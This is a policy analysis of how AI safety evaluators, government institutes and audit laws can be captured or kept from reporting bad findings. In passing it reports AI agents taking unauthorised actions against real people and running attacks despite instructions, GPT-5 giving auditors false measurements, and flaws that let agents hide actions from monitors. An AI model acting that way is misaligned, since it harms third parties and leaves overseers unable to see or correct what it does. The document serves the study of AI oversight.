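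Testing before a release has the same problem. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra but got four, NPR reports. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. The cause was probably the rush to release models, since a company that wanted to hide something would not need to cut every evaluator's time. But a rushed evaluator misses the same things whether or not the company meant to limit the evaluation.

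### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also learn a lot from a developer's staff, who can tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face review, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.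 The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

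OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It says its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter doesn't cover, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It also said it strongly agreed with the letter, which asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outsiders.

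OpenAI has not published the evidence for its account, and METR declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi doubts the company because of its record in earlier disputes, but accepts that OpenAI might have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

Nobody claims that METR gave or received anything for a milder report, so neither account describes a side contract. By the researchers' account, OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator, which would be a serious attack on oversight even without a deal. OpenAI says it enforced ordinary confidentiality rules. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators unless they know exactly what is allowed. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to write those rules down.

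On 22 October METR and Redwood published the summary of their monitoring review, which was critical of OpenAI. In November OpenAI chose METR as one of its four new assessors, so the break with METR that the three feared didn't happen. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but the first phase of the agreement covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

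Assessors' contact with staff remains restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. That works for planned interviews, but an employee who wants to report a problem privately is unlikely to tell the company first. Korbak considers the new terms a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

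### A benchmark, a leaderboard and a shared tester

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came closer to a hidden arrangement. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's support until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open.

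There is no evidence that Epoch agreed to favor OpenAI in return for its funding. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced for an earlier version under different conditions. The case does show that an evaluator can depend on a developer's funding without the public knowing, and that funders shouldn't decide whether their funding is disclosed.

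A developer can also get a flattering result from an evaluator that runs every test honestly. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

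Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said that private testing was open to every developer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies that tested the most versions. Private testing can let a developer select its best score even when the evaluator is independent and has no side contract with it. A developer can do the same by trying three honest verifiers until one passes its model. The remedy is to publish every score.

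OpenAI listed Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among its testers in 2025, and other developers have used the firm too. ITPro describes Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If one company sets up the tests for three developers, one mistake can affect all three, so the three sets of results are weaker evidence than they appear to be. This doesn't suggest a side contract or unusual dependence, and a firm with several large clients may have less to fear from upsetting one of them.

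### Bad news that came out anyway

Evaluators have published a fair amount that embarrasses developers, so dependence doesn't always lead to silence. In their monitoring review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, though the evaluators hadn't checked this.

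METR was also critical of Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. In Anthropic's favour, METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

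Evaluators have also criticised limits on what they were allowed to see. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for judging the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It reported that OpenAI had adopted eight of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent, but hadn't shared the thresholds it used to decide whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI reviewed this criticism before METR published it, so the company's right of approval doesn't stop all criticism.

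Apollo Research charges for its work but has still reported unwelcome results. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* says that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid breaking regulations, although it deceived people less often than o3 did. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its clients would probably have offered some reassurance.

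An evaluator can also commit in advance to correcting the record. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) promised to publish a new review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Anthropic therefore had less to gain from showing METR one version and the public a softer one.

All this makes it hard to believe that developers routinely buy silence, but it is weaker evidence that they never suppress findings. If evaluators made ten damaging findings and developers suppressed five, the public would still see five critical reports and might conclude that the system worked well. The published findings are also partly the ones that harm developers least. A flaw that OpenAI has already fixed does it much less harm than evidence that would delay a release.

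### When alarming results pay

Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries about the opposite bias, toward alarming results. An evaluator that finds a frightening new ability gets attention from the press and funders. The developer can gain as well, since evidence that a model could plan a cyberattack is also evidence that it is very capable. Leicht notes that developers can encourage such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in system cards.

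He also points out that the same donors often fund both evaluation groups and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect arguing for more work for the evaluators. Opponents of regulation can easily use this against them, even if every test is sound.

None of this requires a side contract either, since each party may be doing what brings it attention or money. But it makes it less likely that evaluators and developers have opposed interests, because both can gain when a report exaggerates what a model can do. Even critical findings can benefit the developer. In February 2026, for example, Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. That result is alarming, but it also makes the model look capable. The flaws found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring don't have that benefit,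 so they are better evidence that evaluators are willing to embarrass a developer.

Leicht's argument has a limit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* said that agents probably could not keep a rogue deployment going, which is less exciting than a warning that they could. Evaluators who exaggerate also risk their reputation with the experts who check their work, at least when someone can repeat the test.

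The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different parts of a report. An evaluator that wants both attention and access might overstate what a model can do while judging the company's control of it too leniently. A second evaluator with similar donors and the same need for access would probably do the same. Leicht suggests separating testing from advocacy by having governments or civil society groups commission tests from commercial firms that don't argue for regulation. Those firms would still want to please whoever pays them, but that would no longer be the company whose model they test.

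## Governments and rival developers as overseers

Private evaluators have different funders, but most of them want the same few developers to give them access to models. A government institute is funded by taxpayers, and a rival developer competes for customers with the developer it evaluates, so either might publish a finding that a private evaluator would soften. But governments have political aims, and two rivals can agree to evaluate each other leniently.

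### Public institutes without legal powers

Britain created the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organisation inside the government. It tests AI models before their release, but Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* describes the testing as voluntary. AISI can't require a company to submit a model or punish one that refuses, so it is an overseer but not a regulator. The government announced new AI security plans in October 2026, but in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, says they contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

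The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It still lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

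CAISI seems to publish only a small part of its work. It said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its announcement mentions product improvements, information for the government and testing in classified settings, but doesn't commit CAISI to publishing reports. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI described them in its own post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), as an example of successful cooperation.

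AISI publishes more, under its own name, but its publications mostly describe what models can do and leave release decisions to others. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's main report on AI trends isn't meant to make policy recommendations.

### AISI's unfavourable reports

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, is unflattering to two developers and to AISI itself. In 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking skills test in late July, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm. It admitted that it had given the agents open internet access, had no live monitoring and had misconfigured some of the tasks.

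This is only moderate evidence of independence, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. It had to warn the software platform GitHub and the people the agents had contacted. AISI also stressed that the public can't buy the models in the form it tested, and OpenAI made the same point in its response.

The September report is better evidence because no outside victim forced AISI to publish it. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation that could harm nobody. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, and it warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed the simulation.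 AISI still told the public that OpenAI's newest model behaved worse than the two before it.

AISI published this criticism of OpenAI on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, so its access was already in doubt. OpenAI didn't cut AISI off afterwards. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest hacking test in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes. AISI again had versions without the public safeguards for that test.

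Dependence on access therefore did not stop AISI from publishing bad news. But the September report came out more than three weeks after OpenAI had started to release the model. AISI may have needed that time for analysis, but a developer gains less from an overseer's silence once the model is out. In the running example, hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the developer. If 60 of this comes from releasing the model on time, silence is worth only 40 after the release, and the reward needed to keep the overseer honest falls from 50 to 20. AISI has shown that it will criticise a model already on sale, which is easier than publishing something that could stop a release.

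### Political reasons for silence

A government may want to hide bad news about a developer even if the developer offers it nothing. CAISI lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements, and the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Those duties give CAISI some reason to keep the faults of American models private. Doing so would be leniency or capture without a side contract. State bank supervisors were similarly lenient with banks because they worried about the local economy.

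The published comparisons with Chinese models are only weak evidence of this. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American models in hacking. A separate AISI study found that two other leading open models, which anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Both findings can be true, but the second is less welcome to the US government.

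Secrecy makes the problem harder to judge. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). If a developer says its model passed, outsiders can't tell how hard the test was.

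Britain has less to lose than the United States from embarrassing American companies, because other countries develop much of the AI it uses. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to lead an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. Alarming test results help him make the case for one. But he has also talked of finding a "sweet spot" between safety and encouraging AI development, and he needs developers to keep cooperating with AISI.

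AISI may be most useful because the two governments diverge in this way, but the American government can limit that. According to Mint, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share each model with AISI until US officials had tested it and secured American systems. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. There is no evidence that this was revenge for the August report, in which an Anthropic model had caused most of the trouble, and the White House request also covered OpenAI.

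By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI can lose access without upsetting a developer.

### Overseers that can compel

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, doesn't need a developer's permission to evaluate a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that may include source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

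The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, is also conducting an inquiry into AI developers. It can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It usually examines whether a company misled or harmed its customers, which overlaps only partly with whether a model is dangerous. Australia plans to go further than Britain. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that developers there would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluations.

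A regulator with a legal right to access can't lose it by reporting bad news, which removes one of the strongest inducements a developer has. But the power to punish also gives the developer more to gain from hiding a damaging finding. If the finding leads to a fine of 60 on top of the developer's other losses, hiding it is worth 160 instead of 100, and the reward needed to deter a bribe rises from 50 to 80. Kofman and Lawarree's warning about heavy punishment therefore applies to a regulator's staff as much as to an auditor.

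Giving an overseer the power to compel developers doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and FTC investigations are mostly confidential while they are under way. AISI has no power to compel developers, yet it has published more test results than many regulators would. If the AI Office settled a problem privately with a developer, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the compromise was sensible or lenient.

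### Capture without access

A regulator may also depend on developers for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the companies the rules would cover.

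Experts worried about regulatory capture before the EU's powers took effect. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting (shaping which problems officials discuss), 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. They mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. These are informed opinions about a period when the United States had few AI rules, so they are more useful for identifying channels of influence than for measuring how much influence companies had.

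OpenAI's spending on one of those channels, federal lobbying, has grown since then, from a disclosed $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Lobbying is legal and public, and these sums are small for a company of its size. The spending shows that OpenAI wanted influence, but it is not evidence that any official did the company a favour.

Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could also try to capture a central regulator to hold AI back. Their pressure might not offset the developers' influence, because in Laffont and Tirole's model opposed interest groups can both gain when the legislature knows less. A regulator under pressure from both sides could therefore end up hiding more from the legislature.

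Evidence on staff moves between developers and overseers is thin. AISI reported in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind, which gave it expertise it would have struggled to develop itself. Such hires may bring the industry's view of risk with them. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, however, overseers are lenient because they hope for a later job at the company, so a former employee who never wants to return would lack that incentive.

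Concern about industry ties can also serve other purposes. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to become director of CAISI, but was removed after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials worried about his Anthropic ties while the administration was in a dispute with the company. Removing him may have reduced one conflict of interest, but it also showed his successors that the director needs the White House's approval.

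### Shared money and methods

Public and private overseers are less separate than they look. METR lists AISI among its funders and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR also belongs to a consortium that CAISI's parent agency set up.

| Overseer | How it gets access | If the developer refuses | Ties to other overseers |
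|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary cooperation | No penalty | Funds METR; has tested models with CAISI and done research with Irregular |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | No penalty | Has tested models with AISI |
| EU AI Office | Legal power | Fines | Pays METR for technical advice |
| FTC | Legal power | Can go to court | None known |
| Rival developer | Public models, plus whatever the other company allows | Can still test the public version | Apollo Research's head helped to arrange the 2025 exercise |

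These ties make it less likely that one overseer will expose another, although none of them is improper. Public money makes METR less dependent on private donors, and the AI Office needs the advice. But after its July incident, AISI planned to have METR review what had gone wrong, which would make METR the judge of one of its own funders. METR would have good reasons to be honest, but an investigator that AISI did not fund would be easier to trust.

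Shared methods are probably the bigger problem. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat developing a test and running it as separate jobs, though they note that the boundary can blur. If METR develops a test and the AI Office runs it, both will miss any danger the test can't detect. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having a different group design some of its tests.

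### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A rival developer has its own experts and tests, and does not need grants. In a trial in June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. The models were already public, and the companies relaxed some of the safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic shared its results with OpenAI to avoid major misunderstandings before publishing them in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The two companies released their reports on the same day in August.

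Anthropic mostly used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model, and another copy to score them. OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions, resisted users who tried to talk them out of their safety training, made up facts or schemed.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
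| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main faults | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests; all but o3 flattered users too readily | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get round their safety training; refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
| Main strengths | o3 often did as well as Claude or better | Slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them |
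| Source of unfairness | Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations | OpenAI had written some tests to trip up its own models, which may have made them easier for Claude |

Both companies reported real faults in a competitor's products, so the exercise was more than a courtesy. It also found faults common across developers, which a company testing only its own models might have treated as normal. Bowman and colleagues ran the same tests on Claude and found excessive flattery there too.

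### Does a rival want to expose faults?

The 2025 reports suggest that rivals look hard for each other's faults but are less eager to publish them than their commercial interest would predict, given that any customer a competitor loses may come to them. Bowman and colleagues praised o3 and reported that Claude was, in absolute terms, much better than OpenAI's models at sabotage in a simulation, though they attributed most of the gap to their own software. OpenAI noted that in one test the Claude models did as well as o3 once it allowed for errors by its automatic grader, a result that a company concerned only with winning customers would have left out.

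Both companies also declined to make exact comparisons. They had a good reason, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. But as in METR's review of four developers, no company had to appear as the worst. The faults were also easy to admit by then, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could say that it had improved on several of the problems Anthropic found.

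A rival's test can be unfair even when nobody intends it. When Anthropic used Claude as a grader, Claude didn't see which model it was scoring. But Goel and colleagues found that graders tend to favour models that resemble them, and a model's style is still visible when its name is hidden.

The second prediction is that repeated testing will make rivals lenient. Suppose each of two developers finds an embarrassing fault in the other's model. Publishing it wins the tester 20 in new business and costs the other developer 50. In a single round both will publish, because publishing leaves each 20 better off whatever the other does. Each then loses 30, whereas neither would have lost anything if both had kept quiet.

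If two rival developers test each other every year, a truce becomes attractive. A developer that breaks it gains 20 now but loses 30 in each later round, because the other then publishes too. The truce therefore holds if both value the next round at 40% or more of the present one. No money changes hands, since each developer gives a mild report in exchange for the other's. The truce is also an unusually efficient side contract, because the giver of a favour loses 20 and the receiver gains 50, whereas half of every payment in the running example was wasted.

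One exercise can't show whether rival developers would reach a truce and hold back criticism of each other. Both published criticism in 2025, so there was no sign of a truce, but they also had no previous round to reward or punish. Showing each other the results in advance was sensible, but companies that wanted to agree on a tone would do the same. An outside evaluator running the same tests would make a truce much less valuable, because neither developer could promise the other that its problems would stay unpublished.

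Developers are also unlikely to let their main competitors test the models they keep for themselves, where the greatest dangers may appear. The 2025 exercise covered models that the public could already use. Even for those, each company needed the other's help to relax the filters, so a rival too depends partly on the goodwill of the company it tests.

Bowman and colleagues expect such coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take a lot of organising. The researchers see more promise in publishing tests that anyone can run. A competitor could then test a public model without negotiating with its developer, but the developer could also train its next model to pass the tests.

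## What AI audit laws and pledges would change

Most private evaluation of frontier AI depends on agreements that developers can decline to renew. In 2026, American lawmakers began writing rules for the people who audit AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. So far, the rules mostly define who qualifies as an auditor. They do less to determine who chooses the auditor and who can read the report, which matter more for collusion.

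### What California passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, on 9 September 2026. The state senate had approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to none on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which also reproduces the law. AI Frontiers was mistaken when it wrote in August that the bill had failed.

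CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how legislators gradually removed the protection from lawsuits that AI Frontiers had described. An early version of the bill gave developers a defence against claims over harm caused by a certified model. A later version only had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and legislators then dropped that presumption too. Under the law as signed, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

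Audits under SB 813 are voluntary. The law requires the Government Operations Agency, a state department, to set criteria for verifiers and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year, verifiers must report their methods and any relevant change in their funding to the agency and the legislature, but the law doesn't require them to report their findings.

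AB 1405 has more to say about the audit itself. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California's laws on AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main rules:

1. The auditor delivers its report to the company it audited. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access.
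2. An auditor can't take the work if it has a financial or business tie likely to impair its independence. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie.
3. An auditor can't judge systems that it designed or ran for the company.
4. People working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the company until the audit is over. The company's former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for.
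5. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, and can't punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's standards instead of most of these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Newsom then brought the timetable forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

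### The rules side by side

The table compares these laws with Connecticut's pilot program, the bill in Congress (the FRONTIER Act), the White House accord of September 2026 and the two developers' pledges.

| Rule or pledge | Who selects the overseer | Who pays | How many overseers | Who receives the findings, and can the developer block publication? | What happens to a lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
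| California SB 813 (signed) | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may | None required | No duty to publish; the state hears about methods and funding | It can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 (signed) | The developer | The developer may | None required | The developer; no duty to publish | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The state may approve up to five | The developer can use its certificate in court | Depends on the state's approval |
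| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Typically the developer, among licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | At least one | Federal overseers | Depends on its licence |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Left open | One | Left open | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; non-profits would use their own funds | Accenture, with others in talks in October | No agreed standard for reporting | No legal penalty |
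| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Four | OpenAI, which can keep some findings from the public | No legal penalty |

The effects of these rules described below are inferences from the economic models, using the running example's made-up numbers. California's verifier scheme isn't running yet, and in October the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

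### When only the developer reads the report

In the running example, a developer would spend up to 100 to keep damaging evidence hidden. Under California's laws, it may not have to spend anything. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer, which can keep even an honest and alarming report private. Auditors must also list gaps in their access. That rule is good, since as much evidence can stay hidden because of a short visit as because of a bribe, but it doesn't help the public if they never see the list.

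A developer might still pay an auditor to write a clean report that it can show to courts or customers. But it would often be cheaper to hire several auditors and show only the best result, which AB 1405 does not prohibit.

The ten-year rule on keeping evidence may discourage companies from withholding audit reports, because a victim's lawyers could ask for them. But it might also discourage companies from ordering audits at all. SB 813 doesn't require them to, and a developer that suspects a problem has little reason to pay someone to document it.

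California's agency can act against a lenient verifier without proving a side contract. It must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on a verifier's integrity, so a tacit exchange of mild reports for repeat business could be enough. Such leniency would be hard to detect, because findings don't routinely go to the agency. It would depend largely on complaints, including those from the verifier's own staff.

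The agency will also take advice on its standards from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies might expose a test that favours a competitor, but they would all benefit from easier tests.

### Certificates that help in court

The amendments to SB 813 probably made collusion less attractive. In the running example, a full liability shield raised the reward needed to keep an overseer honest from 50 to 70. If an audit counts only as relevant evidence and saves the developer 10, the reward needed is 55.

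Connecticut's certificates should be worth something in between, because they help a developer in court without fully protecting it, according to AI Frontiers. Since developers could choose from up to five verifiers, shopping for one that will pass a model could be a bigger problem than bribery. If honest verifiers have the error rates used earlier, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, compared with 49% for three. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached would help more than adding a sixth verifier.

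### When the report goes to the government

The FRONTIER Act would take away the developer's power to suppress a report. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors that it supported the part about verifiers, according to CNBC (2026).

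If an unfavorable report goes straight to the government, the developer can suppress it only with the verifier's help, which creates a new reason to bribe the verifier. Direct reporting is still an improvement, because honest verifiers' findings would reach someone who can act on them. But the verifier's honesty would matter far more than it does under California's laws.

None of the rules in the table pays an overseer for reporting bad news. In the running example, a bribe is worth 50 to the overseer, but it loses 20 by betraying its mission and would lose another 100 if exposed. It stays honest if the chance of exposure is above 30%. When the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier may also lose the contract if it reports honestly. If that contract is worth 20, the chance of exposure has to be above 50% to keep the verifier honest.

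A federal licence might give evaluators more to lose if they are caught colluding. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A second verifier could make collusion more likely to be exposed, but developers required to use "at least one" will usually use only one.

Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. A developer that wants to do the minimum would look for the least demanding verifier and would not need to bribe anyone.

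The one-page White House accord would barely raise what a developer must offer an evaluator to stay silent about a problem. It encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company that signs can choose which evaluator to hire and when to drop it. The accord may help mainly by leading more companies to hire evaluators, which would make each evaluator less dependent on any one client.

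### What became of the pledges to embed evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same pledge. Anthropic then said it would bring in employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

CNBC reports that Anthropic is funding this work directly, because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In October it was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to pay for their own trials of parts of the idea. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors in November.

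Both pledges therefore led to real arrangements within about two months, though OpenAI's assessors get less access than its own employees have.

### Does embedding make collusion easier?

The main argument for embedding evaluators inside AI developers is that insiders find more problems. Suppose an outside evaluator catches half of all dangerous models and reports every one, while an embedded team catches 80%. The embedded team then reports more dangerous models as long as it suppresses fewer than three in eight of its findings, so embedding could be worth having even if it makes evaluators somewhat lenient. But this comparison may overstate the benefit because it counts all findings equally, and the findings a team is most tempted to suppress are also the ones that matter most.

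An embedded evaluator also has more to lose. Continued access was worth 40 in the earlier example, but access to a developer's internal models, staff and training runs might be worth 80. A reward for reporting bad news would then have to exceed 80.

Outside funding only partly frees evaluators from depending on AI developers. According to CNBC, METR said in August that donors had promised it around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR can clearly survive financially without a developer's goodwill. But its donors support it to study frontier models, and it still needs developers to invite it to study the unreleased ones.

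The developer can also watch an embedded team more easily. If the team works on the developer's computers and discusses its results in the developer's offices, the developer may know exactly what it found. The team's findings would then no longer be private, and in the running example that privacy halved the reward needed to prevent a deal.

Evaluators and a developer's staff who work together for months may also come to share a view of the risks, and they may hire each other. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final law bars this only during the audit, so an evaluator could join the company as soon as the audit ends. A short ban wouldn't completely remove the temptation of a job offer, but it would make the developer's promise of one less certain and less valuable.

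AB 1405 might not apply to most embedded teams. It covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, which may not include studying whether a model deceives people. Where the law does apply, embedding could conflict with the rule against auditing one's own work. An evaluator could probably recommend a better monitoring system without breaking this rule, but if it stayed to help build the system, someone else would need to test it.

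Embedded evaluators may learn more from conversations with staff than from tests, if staff are willing to talk. Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of events. If he is right about the fear, embedded evaluators will learn less than their deeper access suggests.

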